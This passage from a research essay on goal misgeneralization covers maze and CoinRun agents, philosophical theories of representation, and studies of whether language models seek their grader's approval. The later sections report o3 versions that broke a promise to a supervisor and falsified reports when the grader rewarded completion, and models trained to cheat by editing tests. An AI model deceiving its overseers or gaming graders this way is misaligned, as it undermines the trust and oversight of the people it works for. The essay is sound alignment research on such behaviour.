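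Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner reduces accuracy the most, to 75.9%. This is consistent with a network that pursues the corner, but also with one that pursues only the cheese and recognises it less reliably the farther it is from where it appeared in training.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, also found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, although they often could not explain why it pursued one goal rather than another. The suggestion is plausible, but goals can be fitted to any behaviour by adding more contexts, much as one can keep adding exceptions to the claim that Alexander's robot minimizes blue. Mini and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they tested on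 held-out mazes and needed only three features.

### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through, the maze network produces 128 channels. Each is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, called activations, laid out roughly like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's location, and when they moved the cheese, the high activations moved too. So the network does register cheese in places where it never lay during training, even if the network doesn't always go there. In the CoinRun network, jbkjr and Langosco found no feature that picked out coins regardless of context.

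A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the network does. To check for an effect, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should work equally well. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

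The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, but judging by the 11%, they also seem to carry some other information. A second check, averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Replacing the channels' activations with those from a random maze changed the probabilities of the network's moves by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% when the activations came from a maze with cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues say this result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. But the average includes many squares where the cheese doesn't affect the best move, which would shrink any effect.

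They also edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, out of 32,768 activations at that stage, often made the network head for the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated

(π(a₀ | s₀) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

for each square, where the actions a are the t moves along the shortest path to it. This is the typical probability of making the right move at each step. In 13 × 13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.695 per step, the network would follow a ten-step path without a single wrong move about 3% of the time. That is far better than chance, but it is only partial control. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, and placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit.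 The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

### "The cheese is here" or "go here"

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations and say their edits use the network's "internal motivational API", a set of controls for its motives. But a high value in channel 55 could mean "the cheese is here" or "go here", and the fact that editing the channel redirects the network doesn't show which. If you give a party guest the wrong address, the guest will go to the wrong house because of a false belief about where the party is, while still wanting to go to the party.

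Another of their experiments supports "the cheese is here". They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector throughout a run, the network mostly stopped heading for the cheese. In many mazes it behaved just as it did without cheese, although in a few it did not. Mini and colleagues think the subtraction probably removed the network's ability to see cheese at that location.

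Two further results support the same interpretation. Adding the vector did not affect cheese-seeking, which makes sense if the network already fully detects the cheese, but is more surprising if the vector measures the strength of the network's goal of reaching it. A vector from one maze also worked in another only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a general goal of reaching cheese would probably apply wherever the cheese was.

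The researchers built a similar vector for the corner, from the difference between a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the same maze without one. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner. They think it may raise the priority of going there, but it could also make the network act as though such a path were open. Subtracting the vector did not reduce corner-seeking, which neither explanation clearly predicts.

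Someone who favours the goal reading could reply that the desire for the cheese may be the whole circuit that turns the cheese's location into movement towards it, rather than a separate part of the network. Channel 55 is part of that circuit. This is a reasonable way to use the word "desire", but on this view, editing channel 55 changes an input to the desire without changing what the desire is for.

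An experiment could separate the two meanings by training a new network to use the cheese's location in opposite ways. In mazes with a blue border, the network would receive a reward for reaching the cheese. In mazes with a red border, it would receive a penalty for touching the cheese and a reward for getting as far from it as possible. The experimenter would then find the channels that track the cheese and edit them under both borders. If a high value means "the cheese is here", the network should approach the edited location under a blue border and move away from it under a red one. If it means "go here", the network should approach in both cases.

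This training might itself cause the network to separate location from destination, so the result might not apply to the original network. An easier check would use the original network and compare Mini and colleagues' mazes where it goes to the cheese with those where it doesn't. If channel 55 marks the destination, its activation at the cheese should be weaker in mazes where the network passes the cheese by, even after matching the mazes for distance. If the channel marks the cheese's location, the activation should be about equally strong in both. Equal strength would also count against the idea that the network goes to the corner because it has failed to detect the cheese, although later layers might still fail to use the information.

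### Plans, reflexes and transplanted weights

Researchers have found that some networks represent what the agent is about to do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays a puzzle game in which it pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers edited the agent's internal plans to make it form and carry out routes they chose. They based these edits on probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read information from a network's activations. Edits to the agent's own planned path succeeded between 90% and 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when the probes were untrained. Edits to the planned path of a box succeeded between 56% and 81% of the time.

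In this case, "go here" is a much better description of what the researchers edited, because the representations concern future moves and not just where things are. But a plan is different from a goal, since an agent can change its route and still pursue the same target.

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) reports a search for goals that mostly failed. The agent played Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft, in which it earned rewards for many different achievements. Probes could predict from its activations what it would achieve, gather or make next. But probes that saw only the agent's raw observations did just as well, because it was often obvious from the situation what to do. Using the probes to steer the agent towards other goals did not work. (Arghal and colleagues have also probed a language model, for its picture of a maze and its plans.)

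Changing the agent's weights was more effective. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then gave the original the weights that had changed most. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward. Combining two transplants usually gave the agent both tendencies.

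The study interprets these tendencies as closer to shards that activate in certain conditions than to long-term planning. The finding that two transplants can coexist fits shard theory well. But the transplanted weights came from further training, so they may have added or strengthened a tendency to hunt cows rather than revealed a goal the agent already had.

### The case against goal detectors

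Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, argue that looking inside a network won't help either. Their main reason is multiple realizability, meaning that very different mechanisms can implement the same goal. Two systems may both seek cheese with nothing in common internally, and even a single system may contain several mechanisms for seeking it.

Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate a different pair of clouds of randomly generated points. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Neither kind did better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not directly encode goals.

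The experiment shows that a detector of this kind can fail even in a simple case. It doesn't show that the weights lack the information. If the two tasks call for different answers on some points, one can find out which task a network has learned by giving it those points and looking at its answers. The weights determine those answers, so they must contain the information, and the classifier merely failed to extract it. (If the tasks never call for different answers, there was nothing to detect.)

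Such classifiers also commonly fail because the units in a hidden layer can be put in any order without changing what the network does. Just 10 hidden units have more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and separately trained networks will generally end up with different ones. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier faced this problem if their networks had hidden layers. Mini and colleagues avoided it because they studied the activations of a single network. Xu and Rivera's method, which Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise, also uses activations rather than weights. It is also unclear whether Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had goals to find, since sorting points into two groups is not much like seeking cheese.

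Multiple realizability makes it hard to build one detector for all networks. The maze network alone has 11 channels that track the cheese, plus whatever mechanisms the researchers missed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents learned to find the same line through different colour grids. A researcher can still find the mechanism in one particular network, change it and see what happens, but at least part of this work has to be repeated for each new network.

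Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may depend on things outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Channel 55 raises the same problem, because the cheese was the only object in the mazes apart from the mouse. A channel that tracks cheese might also track anything else that stands out from the walls and corridors.

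## Which of several coinciding properties the goal is about

We may know that an agent is seeking something, and even which of its circuits are responsible, without knowing what it seeks. Throughout the coin agent's training, the coin, the end of the level and certain patterns of pixels always appeared together. What makes its goal about one of these rather than the others?

Philosophers of mind have a version of this problem for perceptions and beliefs. They ask what makes a state of a brain or machine represent one thing rather than another that always accompanied it. Much of the debate is about very simple creatures and devices.

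### A frog, a bacterium and a coin detector

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its natural habitat such things are often flies, so it gets fed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that one could say the frog's visual state represents a fly, or food, or just something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has made a mistake if its state represents food, but not if it represents something small, dark and moving. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that appealing to evolution can't settle which description is right, because where flies and small dark moving things coincide, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other.

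In 1986, Fred Dretske gave the example of an ocean bacterium that cannot survive in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it point it towards magnetic north, which leads it down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, where it dies. This looks like a mistake about where the oxygen is, but one could also say that the magnets indicate the local magnetic field and did so correctly.

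Real bacteria of this kind swim north in the Northern Hemisphere and south in the Southern, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), and both directions take them down. That is some evidence that evolution favoured reaching a certain oxygen level rather than swimming in a particular compass direction, although one bacterium in New England swims south. The bacteria also start swimming this way in response to high oxygen, so they seem to detect oxygen and use the magnetic field only to steer.

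The coin detector comes from Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), excerpted on a Rutgers University course page. The detector in an American drinks machine enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Some worthless slugs also put it into Q, and those are its mistakes. Someone then moves the detector to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and composition as a US quarter. Q is now correct for quarter-balboas, and US quarters count as slugs, although nothing inside the detector has changed.

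More than a dozen philosophers have tried to solve the frog's problem. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that none of their proposals is convincing. The proposals still differ usefully in what they imply about the coin agent.

### What earned the reward

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others reply to Fodor by looking at causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a side effect.

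The same reasoning distinguishes the coin from the wall beside it. Without the wall, the agent would still have earned its 10 points for touching the coin, but without the coin it would have earned nothing. The agent's tendency to run right grew stronger because it led to the coin. The wall was merely present alongside the coin, as the heart's noise accompanies its pumping.

Most defenders of these accounts treat learning as the counterpart of natural selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to language models, arguing that training selects weights for how well they reduce errors. The comparison may suit the coin agent even better. As *Machine learning, functions and goals* points out, reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of an output, and the resulting systems exploit how their outputs affect what they observe next.

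David Papineau's version specifies both a goal and a belief. A desire is for whichever of its effects led past selection to favour it. The belief behind an action is that the conditions needed for the action to satisfy the desire hold. If a desire for food sends you to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Training favoured the coin agent's tendency to run right because running right got coins, so on this account the agent wants the coin. Running right gets the coin only if the coin is on the right, so the agent believes the coin is on the right.

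The apparent proxy goal is thus a cue error. The agent that runs past a displaced coin has the goal its trainers rewarded but a false belief about where the coin is. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out this interpretation, because the training history provides evidence beyond the agent's behaviour.

### Problems with the history

The comparison with the heart works for the wall, but less well for arriving at the right-hand end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The change increases the antelope's oxygen uptake, which lets it graze on higher ground and so improves its nutrition. Every step helped the gene to spread, so none is a side effect. Similarly, running right brought the agent to the end, where it touched the coin, which triggered the reward. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why the agent's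 goal should be the coin rather than the arrival before it or the reward after it.

Millikan would ask what had to be true on the past occasions when the behaviour succeeded. Snapping fed the frog only when there was food where it snapped, so the frog's state represents food. Arriving at the end would have brought no reward without a coin, which favours the coin over the arrival. But the coin would have brought no reward either if the program had not given one for it. Millikan answers a similar worry about oxygen and gravity, which frogs also need, by saying that a state represents only conditions that normally vary with it. The program always rewarded the coin, so the agent doesn't represent that condition. However, the coin also lay to the right in every training level. If constant conditions don't count, it is hard to see how the agent could represent the coin as being on the right, and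 without that belief there is no cue error.

Paul Pietroski objects that Millikan's account leads to wrong predictions. He imagined creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a mutation that lets them detect red. They enjoy the sight, so each morning they climb a hill to see something red, which keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps the kimu avoid snorf. On Millikan's account, the kimu's state therefore represents fewer snorf in that direction, and Millikan accepts this. But the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. The coin agent that runs past the coin is a similar case, since its history explains how the behaviour arose but leads to the wrong prediction.

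In a variation on CoinRun, suppose someone trains a network twice with the same random numbers. One run gives 10 points for touching the coin, and the other gives 10 points for reaching the spot beside the end wall, whether or not a coin is there. In training, the coin is always on that spot, so the rewards are the same at every step and the two runs produce identical weights. The two networks will therefore behave identically in every level anyone can build. Yet on the selection-history account, the coin-rewarded network has the goal of getting coins and is wrong about where they are, while the end-rewarded network has the goal of reaching the end and makes no mistake.

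Defenders of these accounts already accept such results. They hold that two physically identical brains can represent different things, and that Swampman, an imaginary replica of the philosopher Donald Davidson created by accident, would have no beliefs. This position is coherent, but it leaves little room for goal misgeneralization, because an agent whose goal is whatever earned its reward can have the wrong goal only if the reward was for the wrong thing. The agent's training history also doesn't guarantee that it would stop using "right" as a cue once it knew where the coin was, since training never tested this.

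### What the agent can tell apart

Neander also appeals to selection but disagrees with Millikan about the frog. Evolution can favour a visual system only for a sensitivity it has, and the frog's isn't sensitive to nutrition. The frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. The frog can still make mistakes on this view. A frog with a damaged thalamus, for example, will try to catch an experimenter's hand.

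On this account, the coin agent's state represents the coin if the network responded to the coin in training, or the end of the level if it responded only to signs that the level was ending. The evidence is mixed. jbkjr and Langosco found a feature that picked out coins in ordinary levels, but hiding the coin hardly changed the reward of Shah and colleagues' agent.

Neander's theory is about perception, so even an agent that perceives only the end of the level might want something else. Combining the theory with Papineau's account of desire gives us the cue reading again, in which the agent detects the end and wants the coin.

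A stricter account defines the goal by what the agent's choices distinguish, regardless of its history. On this account, an agent that runs to the right-hand end whether or not a coin is there, and rarely turns aside for a coin elsewhere, is aiming for that end. Since it also runs through a permeable wall, "as far right as possible" describes its goal more accurately. This account gives the two identical networks the same goal and correctly predicts what they will do, but it implies that running past the coin is no longer a mistake.

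It is also unclear why, on such an account, the agent's goal should be the end of the level rather than a pattern of pixels, since the agent detects the end only through pixels. Neander's rule for such cases is that a perceptual state represents an object rather than the light from it, because evolution favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. By the same rule, the agent's goal would concern something in the level, because its responses to pixels were a means of responding to what was there.

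Dretske suggested that a creature represents a distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. If it can't, we could just as well say that it represents a fixed list of nearer signs. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, so even a learner's list is eventually complete. The coin agent stopped learning when its weights stopped changing, so on Dretske's suggestion we could just as well say that it seeks any one of a long list of pixel patterns.

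Agents trained with the same reward can differ a lot in what they distinguish. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 maze agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent-2875 strongly favoured purple lines, and did worse than a random agent when both available lines were pure red, green or blue. On Millikan's account, all 512 presumably seek the white line, which doesn't help predict where Agent-439 will go.

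### Use and function

For Dennett, only the shared intentions of the people who design, own and use the coin detector make it a detector of quarters. He applies the same rule to people, with natural selection in place of the designers. But natural selection left no written instructions, and where several interpretations of a function are well supported, Dennett holds that there is no fact about which is right. (A statement about a goal might still be true relative to a particular use.)

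If the coin agent's job is to collect coins, running past one is an error. In a game where the aim was to reach the right-hand end, the same run would be a success, as with the balboas in Panama. Even the agent's original job is less clear than it seems. Langosco and colleagues rewarded it for collecting coins, but they were trying to show that it could learn something else, and it succeeded at that.

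Dennett also imagines a tribe that says "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. Shown acetylene, they call it glug too. This is a mistake if "glug" meant only methane, but not if it meant any gas of that chemical family. Dennett finds nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions that decides which it meant. Teaching them chemistry would make them choose a meaning, but it wouldn't reveal what they had meant before. Similarly, retraining the coin agent with displaced coins wouldn't reveal which goal it had before.

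In reply, Millikan warns in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000) against confusing poor evidence about a history with a history that is itself indeterminate. She accepts that some histories are indeterminate, such as when selection pulls a trait in two directions, but thinks the resulting uncertainty is local. Her warning applies especially well to trained networks, because we can read the program that gave out the reward and repeat the training with one thing changed, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs. Doing this would settle what caused the reward, but not which step in the causal chain was the goal.

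### The mouse and the yellow cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of seeking something yellow. They use it to argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. On Millikan's account they are right if the mouse learned to search because it found cheese. In that case, the mouse makes a mistake if it runs to a yellow sponge. Dennett would probably agree as long as the search serves to feed the mouse, but not if a laboratory kept the mouse to find yellow markers.

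The mouse may discriminate between cheese and other yellow things without being aware of the difference, so an account based on discrimination doesn't necessarily imply that it seeks yellow things, though it may seem to. If the mouse bites the sponge, drops it and keeps searching until it finds cheese, its behaviour distinguishes cheese from other yellow things. If it settles down contentedly with the sponge, "yellow things" is the better description of its goal. Testing only which object the mouse approaches would not separate these two cases.

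An experimenter can separate yellow things from cheese, and the coin from the end of the level, because they can be in different places. Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse to an astronaut who thought she was on her way to the Evening Star and learns that she is on her way to Venus instead. This comparison is misleading because the Evening Star is Venus, so she could not reach one without reaching the other.

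### How finely to specify the goal

Granting that the mouse wants cheese, Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it wants this piece or any piece, now or later, and the whole cheese or only its protein. More generally, they ask how we can distinguish a goal with conditions p₁, …, pₙ from one that also includes pₙ₊₁.

We could add to our description of the coin agent's goal any condition that held whenever it earned a reward. The goal might be to touch a coin, to touch a coin beside a wall, or to touch a coin beside a wall after starting on the left. Each condition can be included or left out, so k conditions give 2ᵏ possible goals, and ten give 1,024. Training would have rewarded the agent identically for all of them.

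Selection-history accounts can easily make goals too specific. Snapping helped the frog only when the fly carried no disease and no crow was waiting nearby, but nobody thinks the frog's state represents those conditions. Millikan also concedes that it is vague whether the frog's state is about a fly, nutrition or certain protein molecules, and that probably no principle will settle it.

With discrimination, one can at least test the conditions. If the agent still goes out of its way for a coin when there is no wall beside it, the wall was not part of its goal. If the conditions don't interact, ten of them need only ten tests. But an agent can also fail a test because it doesn't recognise the coin without the wall.

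Some differences between goals make no difference to behaviour. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward function as a set of symbols whose meaning is the preferences it expresses over ways of behaving. For example, replacing a utility u with

u′ = au + b

where a is positive, changes every number but leaves the preferences the same, so u and u′ mean the same thing.

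By this standard, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the spot beside the end wall mean the same thing in CoinRun's training levels, because they rank every policy in the same order. They mean different things once we include levels where the coin has been moved. How precisely we need to specify a goal therefore depends on which situations we want to cover, and someone who will only run the agent on its training levels doesn't need to distinguish the coin from the end.

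## Language models: the grader's wishes as evidence or as the goal

In reinforcement learning, a language model gets its reward from a grader, which is a program or another model that scores its answers. Developers want the grader to reward what they want, and mostly it does. A capable model may learn what graders tend to reward. It may then treat the grader's standards as evidence of what its developers or users want, which makes them a cue, or it may seek the grader's approval as a goal.

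These two models give the same answers as long as the grader and the developers agree, just as the forager and the lamp seeker both went to the lamp. If the models learn of a disagreement, the one that used the grader only as evidence of the developers' wishes should follow the developers, while the one whose goal is the grader's approval should follow the grader.

### Teaching two copies opposite things

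*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) sets up such disagreements. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition concerns the model's internals, although the paper's test measures only behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the idea of a reward-seeking motivation only to predict an AI's outputs from its inputs, without claiming that anything inside the AI resembles a motivation or a belief.

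The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides from a world in which the grader has a certain preference. The documents never show an AI acting on that preference, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The researchers didn't state the preference in the prompt because a model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that.

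The first version of the test taught only one preference at a time, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents about a fictional EU regulation that favoured list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model took the regulation as a cue to leadership's wishes, reasoning that leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please other authorities adapted in the same way, so the test couldn't show whom a model was trying to please.

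The improved test teaches the model about the grader and a second authority together. In one copy of the model, the grader G prefers a feature f and the other authority D prefers its opposite. In a second copy, the preferences are reversed. If R is how often a copy's answers have the feature, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Telling the model D's wishes is similar to showing the forager where the food is, because a model that used the grader only as a cue to those wishes now knows them directly.

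### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. The features were three neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The test covered six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions, so it required 36 fine-tuned copies of each version.

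Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions. The estimated probability of growth was 1.000 against each of the three other authorities. Gaps between those other authorities changed much less. But the growth was uneven across tests. In one that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 0.171.

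Another experiment tested honesty. To finish a coding task, the model needed an editing tool that it could access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
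|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high when the grader rewarded completion, while the early version's were about twice as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before training on the documents. Perhaps it already assumed that graders reward completion, so only documents teaching the opposite changed its behavior much. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, and the researchers suspect this happened because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

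### How far to trust the measure

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority each time. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning towards the grader. That is plausible, since the training did move the copy towards users, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour isn't enough to show what a model was trained to do. Changes between versions are more trustworthy because every version learned from the same documents.

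Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models, which had learned to cheat by editing the tests when it trained them on coding tasks. On short tasks involving comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have picked up the cheating less strongly, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

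All versions of o3 recalled the documents about equally well when asked directly, but later versions mentioned them more often while working, so better recall during the tests might explain the rise. When the researchers counted only answers whose written reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the rise remained, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. This check is limited, because on ten of the tests it kept at most 1.1% of the early version's answers. The rise also remained when they compared answers with similar lengths of reasoning.

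vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The effect did not replicate. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work, since they had needed many attempts to get reliable results themselves. Either way, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes mainly from one run of one model.

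### Could the grader still be a cue?

A model that aimed only to satisfy leadership, or only to satisfy users, should have followed that group's wishes once it knew them. The tested versions of o3 often followed the grader's wishes even when these conflicted with those of both groups. This is good evidence against the cue reading, as long as the model had both groups' preferences in mind.

In one transcript, a late version of the model recalled that graders reward single quotation marks, didn't mention that leadership preferred double ones, and used single ones. It may have taken the grader's preference as evidence of what everyone wanted. The check for correct recall doesn't exclude such answers, because an answer passed if its reasoning stated at least one authority's preference correctly and none incorrectly. Requiring the reasoning to mention both preferences would be a better check,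 if enough answers passed it.

A transcript from the promise test is much harder to explain with the cue reading. The late version recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and wondered whether the environment was testing for that. It decided that the grader would just run the usual tests of the code, so it made the promise and broke it. Here leadership's wishes served as a possible cue to the grader's, not the other way round. (The researchers chose both transcripts by hand, so neither shows how common its pattern is.)

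*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by the same researchers, describes a case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. Stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4. The model can't have been using the grader's preference as evidence of what the user wanted, because the user had just asked for an odd number.

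The model might also use the grader's preferences as evidence of something the experiment left out, such as code quality. In one of the invented documents, graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise in Python. A model whose goal was to write good code might sensibly rely on such graders over users. For a related reason, Højmark and colleagues suggest a test in which the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but they have not run it. This explanation is less plausible for the honesty results, since they don't concern coding style.

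### Habit, or a means to something else

A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain the honesty results, because the two copies of the late version started out identical and then behaved very differently. Reversing the documents reverses which action the model should expect to earn approval, and its behaviour changed accordingly. This result meets Heyes and Dickinson's criterion about belief, but not their criterion about desire, because the experiment didn't vary what approval was worth to the model.

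So the model may have a more general habit of producing whatever it associates with high scores, much like a sign-tracking rat. Ward and colleagues' intention test could help distinguish this habit from pursuing approval. Suppose the documents described a grader that passes every submission. A model that broke promises to get approval would no longer need to break them, while one with the general habit might continue. Unlike the CoinRun network, a language model could learn that approval is guaranteed.

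Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the design also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. An experimenter could try to separate these motives with documents about graders whose scores no longer affect the model's training or use. A model that wanted approval only to avoid modification should then stop pursuing it. The distinction matters for safety because such a model would have no reason to keep satisfying graders that no longer had power over it.

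The model may not be seeking exactly approval either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model might want its code to pass the tests without caring about the score that passing earns. In most coding tasks, passing the tests and earning the score would coincide.

### More varied training

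Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to propose a similar hypothesis. In that model, with enough variety, reward-seeking can win out even if it is very improbable at the start.

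A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose each training episode in which a strategy can succeed multiplies its weight by e^0.01, and there are 1,000 episodes. In a single environment, a trick that works only there gains a factor of e^10, and so does the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the episodes are spread over ten environments, each local trick gains only e^1, while the general strategy still gains e^10. Its relative gain is e^9, or about 8,100, so it overtakes tricks that began 1,000 times as common. (This ignores the fact that a model seldom tries a rare strategy, which would slow its growth at first.)

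The same calculation favours anything that works in many environments, including arithmetic and working out what the developers want. Varied environments therefore don't favour pursuing approval over pursuing the developers' wishes unless the two conflict in some of them. When they conflict, the grader determines which behaviour gets stronger.

Scattering the coins fixed the problem in CoinRun, but a similar fix may fail for language models. It worked in CoinRun because the reward stayed with the coin when the coin moved. If the proxy is the grader's approval, no added training example can reward the model for giving up approval, because the grader's score is the reward. Developers can correct the grader, but a model that seeks approval and anticipates the correction will score just as well as one that shares the developers' aims.

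### Telling inability from a different goal

Because a model that fails to do what its developers want may simply be unable to do it, Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural tests with probes of the model's activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B complete text maps of 300 mazes without keys, which were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open to densely walled. They ran the model ten times in each maze and compared every move with the best available ones.

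The model made good choices less often in larger and more densely walled mazes, as expected if its ability was the limit. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. An agent that had only learned to head for one corner, like some of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, would have done badly on these variants. But useless keys did affect the model. In the maze with two equally short routes, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it.

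The probes recovered a rough map from the activations, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and also recovered plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Its activations held more of the layout and the longer plan before it reasoned in writing, and were more focused on the next move afterwards.

A decoded map can help explain a bad move. If the model steps away from the goal but towards where its map places the goal, the mistake probably comes from its map of the maze. If the map is right and the model still heads for a useless key, inability is a less convincing explanation. But the map is coarse, and decoding it took non-linear probes, which can compute some of the information they appear to read from the model. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

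There is some evidence that a language model can use an internal representation of its grader. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found such a representation in Claude Fable 5, and that steering the model against it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the result of editing channel 55 in the maze network. Weakening a model's representation of what the grader wants would lower its reward whether it used the grader as a cue or sought approval. Probing for leadership's preference while the model was following the grader's would be more informative. If the model represented both, it would be harder to argue that it had lost the information about what leadership wanted.

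### Two unknowns

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling an answer as deceptive in this sense requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and the paper argues that we often know neither.

One of the paper's examples is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned response. This test is fairly easy to interpret because hardly anyone doubts that the dog wants to go out.

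A language model's goals are uncertain partly because models readily play roles. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may be trying to mislead someone, or may only be playing the character it was given. Its beliefs are uncertain because a prompt can apparently change them. If a model contradicts something it said in another conversation, it may be lying, or the new context may have led it to believe something different. The paper concludes that attributing beliefs and goals to current models is difficult at best, and that there may not always be enough to determine which ones a model has. It recommends putting a model in closely related scenarios that vary what it believes, which first requires learning how contexts affect its beliefs.

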